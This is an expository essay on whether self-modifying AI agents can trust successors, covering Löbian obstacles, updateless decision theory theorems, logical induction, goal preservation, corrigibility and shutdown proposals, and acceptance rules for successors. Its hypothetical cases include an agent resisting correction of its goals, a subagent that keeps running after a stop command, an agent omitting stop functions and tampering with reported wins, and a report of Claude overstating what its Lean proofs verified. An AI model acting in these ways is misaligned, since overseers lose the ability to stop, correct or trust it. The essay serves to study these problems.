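A real agent has limited time and can search only for proofs up to some length. In principle, a theory can prove that all its own proofs up to a fixed length have true conclusions, because the argument can go through them one by one. But the number of proofs to check grows exponentially with the length, so this is impractical for proofs of any useful size.

Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem suggests that there is no easy general shortcut. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program that cooperates with another program if it can find a proof of at most k steps that the other will cooperate. When two copies of this program meet, the theorem shows that both will find such a proof and cooperate if k is large enough. The formal theory they search in can prove that the programs cooperate if a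 short proof of cooperation exists, and this is enough to guarantee that the short proof exists.

The kind of argument that helps two programs cooperate creates a problem for an agent that wants to approve a successor. If the agent had a short general proof that its own short proofs of safety are correct, a similar argument would yield short proofs that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. The paper is about cooperation, so this extension to successors is an inference.

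Nobody yet knows how tight the limit is. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem: if a theory needs k symbols to prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", how many symbols may it need to prove the statement itself? With an exact answer, designers could calculate how far an agent with a given amount of computing time could trust its own reasoning.

### Agents that do not reason by proof

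Present-day AI agents don't choose their actions by formal proof. The coding agent's gate is a test suite, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it because passing the gate doesn't require a proof that the gate's verdicts are correct. People also appoint successors and revise their own methods without first proving that they reason soundly. The clear examples of the obstacle come from formal models, so it may affect only agents built on formal logic rather than intelligent agents in general.

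Fallenstein and Soares partly accept this. In the abstract of their report on the subject, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they grant that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They defend the approach by arguing that proof is the best formal model of abstract reasoning available, and that results about it may lead to more widely applicable ideas. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* likewise argues that the two failures it describes matter beyond its own formalism.

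Another defence of proof is that the potentially catastrophic changes that worry Yudkowsky require more confidence than test scores can give, and proof is one of the few known ways to get it. But Hibbard's point about premises applies here too, so proof may add less confidence than it seems to.

The defence by analogy seems better. Suppose a candidate repairs 85 of the 100 stored bugs and will also choose the next candidate. The tests measure how well it repairs bugs, but not how well it will judge its successors. The company would have to trust that judgement on general grounds, as the proof-based agent does, although Löb's theorem no longer restricts those grounds.

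Some recent work no longer requires certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification of a successor, and aims only for approximate trust over a limited number of steps. The titles listed under *tiling agents* on LessWrong, an online forum, show a similar shift. In 2014 and 2015 contributors were still proposing new logical constructions, including a version of parametric polymorphism that counts down from infinite numbers. By 2018 they were trying to obtain tiling from probabilities.

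## Can an agent trust a successor on probable grounds instead of proof?

Under Löb's theorem, an agent that demands proof cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues point out that this removes an obstacle but does not show that such agents would trust their successors. They try to show this in their March 2025 theorems, which they call mathematical sketches.

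### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Imagine a system that gives probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. If Löb's theorem carried over, then whenever the system proved "if φ has a probability of at least 90%, then φ is true", it would also prove φ. The false statement 0 = 1 is a counterexample:

1. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it also proves that "0 = 1 is false" has a probability very close to 1.
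2. It knows that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. It therefore proves that 0 = 1 has a probability below 90%.
3. A false statement implies anything. So the system proves "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1".
4. By the supposed theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1, which no consistent system does.

An ordinary theory fails at the second step. It can prove that 0 = 1 is false, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

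The system can't know its own probabilities exactly, though. If it gives the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 30%" a probability of 30%, the sentence is false, and if it gives it 29%, the sentence is true. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a framework that avoids the contradiction by letting a system know its probabilities only to within a margin, which can be as small as we like but never zero. The margin also breaks the usual proof of Löb's theorem, which requires the system to know exactly what it has established. The framework shows that such reasoning can be consistent, but Demski and colleagues note that it is not computationally feasible.

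### Trust as leaving a successor alone

In Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it can. The two may be the same agent at different times. Suppose that on Monday the coding agent can edit the rules it will follow on Tuesday. It trusts its Tuesday self if no available edit has a higher expected utility than leaving the rules alone.

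The definition replaces proof with a comparison, so Monday's agent can trust Tuesday's even if it expects some mistakes. But trust depends on which modifications are available, so an agent whose only possible edit is to delete all its code will trust almost any later self. The definition also applies between people and machines, such as when people decide whether to leave an AI system's decisions alone.

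Ordinary agents can fail this test even when they reason without error. In the counterfactual mugging thought experiment, a perfect predictor named Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands on heads, an agent that takes the result into account expects only to lose $10 by paying, so it refuses. The same agent would therefore want, before the flip, to rewrite its later self so that it pays.

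Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. It calculates expected utility with its prior, the probabilities it started with, so it pays the $10 and doesn't need to rewrite itself.

Dai proposed two versions of UDT. UDT 1.0 chooses only an action for the current situation, while UDT 1.1 chooses a policy, which gives an action for every situation that might arise. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button in each of two rounds. It always knows which round it is in, but it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares policies and picks green for both rounds. A UDT 1.0 agent that thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red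 values green at 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red at 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red.

### Two simple theorems

The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and needs one assumption, called Policy Fairness, that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. An environment may punish an agent for walking east, but not for how it makes decisions. Any result of this kind needs some such assumption, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying as they are.

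Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because there is always another policy with the same outward behaviour, the same value and no self-modification. For example, an agent that would edit its rules on Monday to work more slowly on Tuesday could leave its rules alone and still work more slowly on Tuesday.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation fixes every action in advance, and no part of the agent has to trust another. The Vingean principle requires an agent to trust a successor without knowing its actions in advance, and no powerful agent could work out its whole policy in a single calculation.

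UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it leaves later choices open, but it can fall into traps like the one with the buttons. The second theorem rules out these traps by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as the action it actually takes. The agent with the buttons violates this because it values pressing green twice above pressing red twice, but pressing green once below pressing red once. With Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Replacing that action with an ordinary one leaves the policy's value unchanged, so by Policy Coordination the ordinary action must be at least as good.

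This is close to assuming the conclusion. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that the agent regards its own choices as good. Demski and colleagues themselves call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

### The third theorem

The third theorem also concerns UDT 1.0, but here the agent has to reason about how it will decide later. It replaces the earlier assumptions with five finer ones:

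- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other situation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth as much as an ordinary action that looks the same from outside, given that the agent will later do what the modification would have forced.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. Suppose the agent knows only that its later action will be the one from the best pair of present and later actions. It must then expect at least as much as that best pair is worth.
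- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose each action by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know which action that will be.

Suppose the coding agent has one bug to repair on Monday and one on Tuesday, and can repair each quickly or thoroughly. The expected utilities are:

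| | Quick on Tuesday | Thorough on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick on Monday** | 4 | 7 |
| **Thorough on Monday** | 6 | 9 |

On Monday the agent can also take a self-modifying action m, in which it repairs the first bug thoroughly and inserts a rule that forces a quick repair on Tuesday. Let m̂ be the ordinary thorough repair that looks the same from outside, and let b be the forced quick repair. V(x, y) is the expected utility of doing x on Monday and y on Tuesday, V(x) is the expected utility of x when Tuesday's action is left open, and x always stands for an ordinary action. The proof is a chain:

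1. V(m) = V(m̂, b), by Fine-Grained Fairness. In the example both are 6.
2. V(m̂, b) ≤ the highest V(x, b) for any x, since m̂ is one of the options. This is still 6.
3. That is ≤ the highest V(x, y) for any x and y, since b is one of the options for Tuesday. The best pair is worth 9.
4. That is ≤ the highest V(x, "Tuesday's action from the best pair"), by Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent now has only a description of Tuesday's action and must still expect at least 9.
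5. That equals the highest V(x, "the action that looks best on Tuesday"), by Action Coordination.
6. That equals the highest V(x), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will take the action that looks best on Tuesday, so stating this adds nothing.

The self-modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. A rule forcing a thorough repair on Tuesday would be worth 9, which is also no better than leaving Tuesday's choice open.

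### How much do the assumptions ask?

The theorem depends most on the fourth line, Faith in Joint Argmax. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A player can be sure of choosing the move that looks best after some thought and still not know whether it will win a piece or merely delay defeat. The agent in the theorem doesn't need to know its later action, but it must either value that action as accurately as if it did or overrate it. They concede that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle.

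If the coding agent were only half sure that "Tuesday's action from the best pair" means the thorough repair, it would value a thorough repair on Monday followed by that action at (6 + 9) / 2 = 7.5. Modifying itself to force the thorough repair would be worth 9, so it would prefer to do that. The agent can look up the answer when the table has four entries, but not when there are thousands of possible repairs, so the assumption fails in just the cases where trust would be useful.

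An agent can also overrate its later self. If it wrongly expects that self to make brilliant choices, it satisfies the theorem's assumption and leaves that self alone, so meeting the theorem's conditions for self-trust doesn't rule out overconfidence.

Limited Self-Modification is restrictive, since one new line in a memory file can change an agent's responses to thousands of bug reports. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax it considerably, but they think some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent judges actions by their consequences. If it changes how it handles a single report, it can see the result and learn from it. If it permanently adds a rule for all future reports, the consequences continue indefinitely, so it will only ever have seen some of them. The rule may work for a thousand days and still cause a disaster on the next. A trial period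 does not solve this problem, because the agent learns only the value of a temporary change.

All three theorems also apply better to protecting existing safeguards than to choosing improvements. The agents in them already take the best action by their own estimates, and thinking uses none of their time or resources, so they have nothing to gain from better code. A real coding agent does gain from better search code, because it cannot work out its best action in the time it has. The theorems also don't rule out changes that don't affect expected utility, such as deleting logs that the utility function ignores.

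### Trust in one's own later beliefs

The trouble with Faith in Joint Argmax arises because an agent may have all the facts it needs and still not have worked out what follows from them. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner designed for this condition, called a logical inductor. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day, as a separate process proves new theorems and as the inductor has more time to compute. It can treat Goldbach's conjecture as very likely, which the Gödel machine cannot do.

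"Logical Induction" bases its standard of rationality on betting. Garrabrant and colleagues require that a reasoner be hard to exploit, meaning that if its probabilities serve as prices, no betting strategy that a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. This requirement is weaker than the one in a classic argument for the laws of probability, which says that anyone who breaks those laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The classic argument assumes a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of the reasoner's beliefs, and no limited reasoner could avoid losing to such an opponent.

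They derive several forms of self-trust from this requirement. In one, a logical inductor's present expectation of a quantity matches its prediction of its later expectation. For example, it won't settle into estimating that a program has few bugs while predicting that tomorrow it will estimate many. In another, if the inductor conditions on its future self giving a statement a probability above 70%, it now gives the statement a probability of roughly 70% or more.

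*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contrasts this with the corresponding principle for proofs, which a strong reasoner cannot accept in general without becoming inconsistent. Logical inductors avoid this problem because their trust relies on limited-precision access to their future beliefs. Exact access would be undesirable anyway. For example, a sentence could state that the future self will give it a probability below 30%. If the present self learned that the future probability would be exactly 30%, it would know that the sentence is false and should not defer to that probability. Slightly blurring the threshold avoids the conflict, much as in Christiano's framework.

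This kind of self-trust is useful for the tiling problem because it does not require the reasoner to foresee its later beliefs. It also follows from a general standard of rationality, whereas the 2025 theorems have to assume something like it. But the guarantees hold only in the long run and may fail on any particular day. They also apply to beliefs rather than to the actions that tiling is about. Finally, they describe one reasoner with more time to think, whereas a candidate successor may be a different program.

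### Why the two theories do not yet fit together

Nobody has yet combined UDT and logical induction into the tiling theorem that Demski and colleagues want, although the two seem well suited to each other. Demski and colleagues explain that UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. An agent that kept the commitments it would have made then would be following arbitrary judgements. In *coherent care*, Demski describes a drawback UDT has even without logical induction, which is that someone has to supply the prior, and asks which mathematical truths it should contain.

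In a variation on counterfactual mugging, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice flips first. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw, UDT 1.1 uses that evidence and pays if the estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores the evidence and always pays. UDT learns from observations except where it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want it to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, so that a bad starting point does little harm, but they do not yet know how to do this.

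It is unclear what should count as an observation for UDT. A reasoner's beliefs can change through thought alone, so Demski and colleagues treat its entire belief state as the observation. UDT then needs a probability for each possible belief state. But at any time, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be longer than any statement that has one. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that deals with this size problem. UDT must also estimate sensibly what would follow from each possible action, and Demski and colleagues can only conjecture which further conditions would be enough for that. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT that Demski and colleagues do not consider very good, and it did not yield a tiling theorem.

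### Later results

Demski has since published a second paper, *Communication & Trust*. In the 2025 theorems, self-modifying actions form a separate class and always work as intended. According to his *understanding trust project update*, the new paper drops this assumption, and the agent instead assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to real software, where an ordinary command can corrupt a program by accident. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement.

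*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the chess-move assumption. If the agent's valuation of its later choice falls short by at most ε, then self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. This follows easily from the chain above, because the proof uses the assumption only once. The manuscript also claims that the average shortfall tends to zero for an agent that learns over many rounds. This requires further conditions, for example that the agent keeps trying every combination of present and later actions, though ever more rarely. This longer argument is best treated as a claim for now. Even if it is correct, an average that tends to zero allows occasional large errors, and an agent that ruins itself in an early round can't learn from later ones.

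In *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile for the research training programme MATS, Demski writes that he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and wants to model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents progress in AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second. An incumbent judging a differently built candidate is in a similar position to the first inductor.

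Demski and Anson Berns have used AI systems to help produce several results about this model. In *what comes with cheap math*, Demski describes having Claude check the proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. He had not read the Lean proofs or the exact statements they prove, and had already found several large gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified. He also warns that the model leaves out updateless reasoning and self-fulfilling prophecies, so it would not cover a successor whose behaviour depends on whether its predecessor trusts it.

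## Will a more capable successor keep the same goals and accept correction?

An agent can trust its successor and still be wrong about what the successor will aim for. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals when it changes itself. If he is right, designers will need little extra work to make a successor keep the same goals, but will find it harder to make it accept correction.

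### The argument that agents protect their goals

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent ranks its options by how well they serve the goal it has now.
2. It foresees that a later self with a different goal would make different choices.
3. Those choices would do less for its present goal.

The agent therefore prefers to keep its goal. Suppose the coding agent has the goal of producing working software and could change that goal to closing bug reports. It predicts that it would then close reports without fixing anything, so it doesn't make the change.

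The third premise has exceptions. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because this can make it easier to strike deals with other agents. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Someone orders it to change its goal to ecosystem preservation. The machine works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing, so it rewrites its goal. In both cases, the agent replaces its old goal because doing so serves that goal.

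Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting any goal it has. Their argument limits what we can predict about an agent from its rationality alone. It matters less for an agent designed to rank its options as the first premise describes.

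It is also unclear how often agents will meet the premises. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow finds that randomly selected desires only bias an agent towards certain choices, though one of these biases is towards preserving its desires. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions a similar argument, that agents will protect their own existence. An agent may have several goals, and one of them, such as respect for people's wishes, could conflict with self-preservation. Designers therefore can't assume that an agent will protect its goals until they have looked at how it makes decisions.

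### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives everything the maximum score. Its value function, the formula it uses to add up expected future utility, determines whether it types the command.

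Suppose the agent has ten games left and gets one point per win. It will win eight games if it tries to, and one if it stops caring about chess. Leaving aside any discount for later games, three kinds of agent would value the command as follows:

| Agent | Which utility function scores later games? | Whose play does it predict? | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
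| **Hedonistic** | The one it will have then | Makes no difference after switching | 8 | 10 |
| **Ignorant** | The present one | Its present self's | 8 | 8 |
| **Realistic** | The present one | Its changed self's | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because it expects its later self to be perfectly satisfied. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't realise that the command will affect how it plays, so it may type the command for no particular reason and then lose nine games out of ten. The realistic agent foresees those losses, still counts them as losses, and keeps its goal.

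Only the realistic agent meets the first two premises of Omohundro's argument. The hedonistic agent doesn't judge the future by its present goal, and the ignorant agent doesn't foresee how it will change. Designers can easily build an ignorant agent by modelling it as separate from the world it acts on. Everitt and colleagues consider the hedonistic agent more dangerous because, after switching goals, it may aim only to survive and keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop.

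### What the theorem on realistic agents shows

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as measured by the original utility function. Their proof considers an agent that has acted optimally so far and could switch to a policy that would choose badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, that one bad choice makes the new policy worth less than the original. An optimal agent therefore rejects it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

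The agent can still modify itself by adopting faster code that makes the same choices, and its designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to its utility function. Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies of a realistic agent, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

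The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. A later policy may behave badly elsewhere, so testers who put a successor in an artificial situation could see bad behaviour that the theorem allows. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, because performance is measured by the value function these agents maximise.

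That measure may also be wrong, and a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the agent to keep learning what people want, it may modify itself to stop learning, because its current utility function gives it no reason to accept a different one.

In this model, only the agent can change itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can effectively die. They add a "delusion box", which lets the agent alter its own inputs, and compare agents that seek rewards, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves entirely as expected. They find that, under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent acts exactly as if its only task were to keep its code intact. This is probably because an agent that can give itself the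 maximum reward can gain only more time to receive it. An agent can therefore preserve its code perfectly without doing what its designers built it to do.

### Errors that grow and errors that do not

The theorem on realistic agents assumes that they always choose the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that may make suboptimal choices, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or care too little about the future. Only suboptimal choices can make performance decay exponentially as the agent modifies itself. The possible loss from the other three flaws doesn't grow over time.

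In their model the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is below 1. The most it can ever expect is therefore 1/(1 − γ). The agent's choices at the start may fall short of the best expected value by up to ε. By step t, the expected value it can still lose from that point on is at most

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the maximum value is 10 and the possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 0.8 by step 21, and the full 10 by step 45. A disaster at step 45 reduces the value calculated at step 1 by less than 0.1, so the agent can accept a rewrite that causes one and still be within its margin of error. The possible loss reaches its maximum sooner if the agent discounts the future more steeply. With γ at 0.5, this happens by step 6.

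An agent with a wrong utility function but perfect choices doesn't decay this way. It judges each rewrite by the same wrong function and rejects any that would do worse by it, so the original error persists without growing. That error may still be large. If γ is 0.99 and the agent's predicted probabilities are off by at most 1%, the formula allows a loss of about 99.5 out of a possible 100, and the true worst case is at least half of that.

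These are worst cases, since Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody can correct it. They don't claim that every such agent will decay. If the designers discounted the future as steeply as the agent does, they would also regard the total loss as no more than ε. The decay matters when the designers care about the distant future but gave the agent a discount for convenience, for instance because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Real agents are likely to have several of these faults at once, and any error in choosing is enough to make exponential decay possible.

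### Passing on the off switch

People could repair some of this damage if the agent let them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. The agent must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, must not deceive or manipulate them, and should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop it as it modifies itself and builds other systems, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

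Without that last requirement, a company could lose control of a coding agent's work even if the agent always stops on command. The agent might start a second agent on another server to finish a long repair. When an engineer presses the stop button, the first agent stops but the second continues. The first agent has still obeyed its rule, which applies only to itself. If it had instead replaced itself with a new version, the rule would no longer apply to any running agent.

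Soares and colleagues examine utility indifference, a method based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. The agent uses a normal utility function if nobody presses the shutdown button and a shutdown utility function if somebody does. After a press, it also receives a correction equal to the normal utility it would have expected without a press minus the shutdown utility it expected with one. It therefore expects the same total either way, so it won't sacrifice any utility just to make a press more or less likely.

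The correction also removes its reason to build stoppable machines. In their example, an agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose adding a stop function costs 1 point of normal utility, and machinery that keeps running after a press costs 1,000 points of shutdown utility:

| | Normal utility | Shutdown utility | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
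| **Machinery stops on command** | 99 | 0 | 99 − 0 = 99 | 99 |
| **Machinery doesn't stop** | 100 | −1,000 | 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function, however small the drawback of including it and however large the damage from omitting it, because the correction fully compensates the agent for that damage. Utility indifference therefore fails the inheritance condition completely. It also leaves another opening for manipulation, since the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever it gets bad news. Armstrong's own version avoids the stop-function failure but makes the agent take bad gambles, as if it held false beliefs.

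Soares and colleagues argue that an explicit penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons leaves the agent's underlying motive in place, so the agent will search for harmful options that the penalty doesn't cover. Telling it to pass on the shutdown behaviour "at all costs" doesn't work either, because it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions, and could not say how many resources an agent should be willing to devote to keeping its successors stoppable.

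### Later proposals on shutdown

A later approach, causal indifference, aims for an agent that prepares for a shutdown instruction but doesn't try to influence whether it comes. Suppose the agent on the building site treats the chance of a press as 1% whatever it does, and receives no correction. Machinery that stops is worth 0.99 × 99 = 98.01, and machinery that doesn't is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. The agent now has a reason to include the stop function. But if it thinks a press is less likely than about one in a thousand, it will leave the function out again, so the protection depends on its estimates and on how heavily its utility function weighs a failed shutdown.

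*Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the aim as an agent that approves of its own shutdown function, adds one if it finds none, and preserves this behaviour in whatever it builds. The aim alone does not provide a utility function that would produce this behaviour.

Other proposals make correction the agent's main purpose. Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, describes Max Harms's CAST, in which the agent's final goal is to empower the people it works for without manipulating them. A successor that nobody could correct would defeat that goal, so the agent has its own reason to pass corrigibility on. Gillen objects that the agent helps people design its next version and refrains from "fixing" that version only because they don't want it to. This gives it an incentive to let them make certain mistakes,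 so the proposal depends entirely on how firmly the agent refuses to manipulate them.

### Would an aligned agent need any of this?

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, published on Arbital, Paul Christiano doubts that self-modification needs a special theory. He argues that if an agent shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do, it can also estimate the value of building a particular successor as well as we can. It won't predictably overrate or underrate that value, so it will balance caution against speed as we would want. If extra reliability is needed, an agent with human-level ability can work on that too. He therefore concludes that researchers should concentrate on aligning the first agent.

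Salib (2026), in *AI will not want to self improve*, reaches a related conclusion without assuming that the agent shares our values. He argues that the usual reasons for people to fear more capable AI also apply to an AI considering whether to improve itself, so many such systems will probably avoid it. He allows that some may fail to see the danger and others may solve the alignment problem for themselves. But a successor that is safe for the agent's goals isn't necessarily safe for ours. The next generation will also come from the agents that do improve themselves, even if they are only 1 in 100.

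Christiano's argument is sound if its assumptions hold, and the decay that Tětek and colleagues describe doesn't refute it. An agent that really shared our values would care about step 45 as much as we do, so it wouldn't accept a rewrite that ruined everything at that step. The argument is much weaker for an agent whose values are only nearly right. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Christiano expects a distorted copy of someone's preferences to persist through later agents or "to drift further".

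One of Christiano's answers is that there won't be many changes. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by more than 13, which soon makes the original work obsolete, so he expects tens of changes, not billions. Having fewer changes reduces the accumulated risk that worries Yudkowsky. If each change carries an independent one in a thousand chance of ruin, thirty changes carry a total risk of about 3%, but if the chance is one in a hundred, the total is 26%. Christiano expects the chance to be low because few bugs would change what an agent aims for while leaving its behaviour almost intact, and because earlier versions can monitor later ones.

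His other answer is that errors may shrink instead of building up. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't know them exactly, because it knows that the overseer would want a better approximation. Agents that start close enough to corrigible should then become more corrigible with each generation. Gillen replies that this process corrects only the faults somebody can notice. He compares it to testing a cargo ship on a lake when it will have to survive an ocean storm ten years later. An agent may follow good habits until it thinks hard about them and decides to drop them, and it's possible that neither the agent nor its overseers will foresee this. Training against each visible fault may also teach the agent to pass the tests without removing the cause of the faults.

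Gillen concludes that this route is almost certain to fail, but his evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. He reaches it by imagining faults that could survive testing, and he admits that this method could overestimate the risk. His examples show, however, that an agent can be honest and well calibrated about everything it has examined and still misjudge its successor's goals. Christiano's objection therefore holds for a fully aligned agent, but designers who can't tell whether theirs is fully aligned still need a rule for its successors.

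Christiano also doubts that rules for licensing successors are promising unless they correspond to real improvements in an agent's predictions. People can measure how well an agent predicts, but that measure, like the count of repaired bugs, wouldn't reveal a change of goal. A coding agent whose only goal is to close bug reports can still predict which repairs will work.

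## What counts as a genuine gain in predictive accuracy?

Christiano's suggestion that licenses should track real improvements in prediction has two problems. A candidate's score can rise even if its predictions haven't improved, and better prediction doesn't guarantee that the candidate is fit to take over the decisions.

### Rules that ask for better prediction

A predictor is a program h that takes a case x and returns an answer h(x), such as whether a proposed repair will work. Its true risk is its average loss on new cases from the same source:

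R(h) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

Here y is the right answer, and the loss ℓ runs from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for the worst. If the loss is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, the true risk is the error rate, so a predictor that is right on 70% of new cases has a true risk of 0.3. As with the true score, a test can only estimate the true risk.

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) builds an acceptance rule on this definition. The rule compares the incumbent and the candidate on validation questions not used in training, and accepts the candidate only if its average loss is lower by at least 2ε + τ. The margin of error ε is large enough that, with a high probability chosen in advance, all the predictors the agent is allowed to adopt have an average validation loss within ε of their true risk. The threshold τ is the smallest real gain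 that the designers want to accept.

Suppose ε is 2 percentage points, τ is 1 point and the incumbent gets 30% of the questions wrong. The candidate is then accepted only if it gets at most 25% wrong. Even if the test understates the candidate's error rate and overstates the incumbent's by the full 2 points, the incumbent's true error rate is at least 28% and the candidate's is at most 27%. Since each accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least 1 point, an agent that starts at 30% and could at best reach 10% can make no more than 20 changes.

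The guarantee holds only if all the questions and future cases are drawn independently from the same unchanging source and a second gate caps the agent's capacity. Without that cap, no useful ε exists. Designers can reuse the questions for later candidates only if they fixed the permitted set of predictors and the thresholds before seeing the questions.

*Supervised structure learning* (2023) has a different rule, for a learner deciding whether to enlarge its model of the world. The larger model must have greater Bayesian evidence, meaning that it assigns a higher probability to the observations so far, averaged over its possible settings. It must also improve on the smaller model in expected free energy, which reflects how much information the learner expects to gain from the switch. This rule doesn't need separate test questions, because a model that spreads its probability over too many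 possible observations assigns less to the ones that occur, which lowers its evidence. But the rule only covers additions to a model, and choosing a whole successor involves much more.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

An error rate is a crude measure for a predictor that gives probabilities. If an update turns out to be safe, a forecaster that gave it a 51% chance of being safe and one that gave it 99% both count as right. Scoring rules take the probability itself into account. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both.

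Suppose the coding agent believes a repair has a 70% chance of working. The table shows the average loss it should expect from reporting different probabilities. The last column uses a third rule, the plain difference between p and o.

| Reported chance | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| **70%** | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| **90%** | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
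| **100%** | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If the agent believes 70% but reports 90%, for example, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Under the first two rules, the agent scores best by reporting the 70% it believes. A rule is strictly proper if this holds for every possible belief. Under the plain difference, the agent scores best by claiming certainty, so a gate that used this rule could accept a candidate whose only change was to round all its probabilities to 0% or 100%.

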